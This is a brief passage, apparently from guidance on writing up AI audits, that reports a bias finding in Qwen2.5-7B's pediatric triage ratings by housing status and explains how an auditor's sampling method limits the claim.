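Qwen2.5-7B gave more urgent triage levels to children described as lacking stable housing than to the same children described as having it, even though the prompt told it to ignore housing. With deterministic decoding, the net gap was 30.7 percentage points on 352 vignettes from well-documented visits to one children's hospital. The vignettes excluded behavioral-health visits and most of the highest-urgency patients. The audit did not test incomplete notes, other hospitals or live triage.

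An auditor who drew the vignettes at random from all eligible visits can also include the population interval in the claim and name those visits as the population. An auditor who wrote the vignettes or chose them for convenience should state that the result applies to the vignettes tested.
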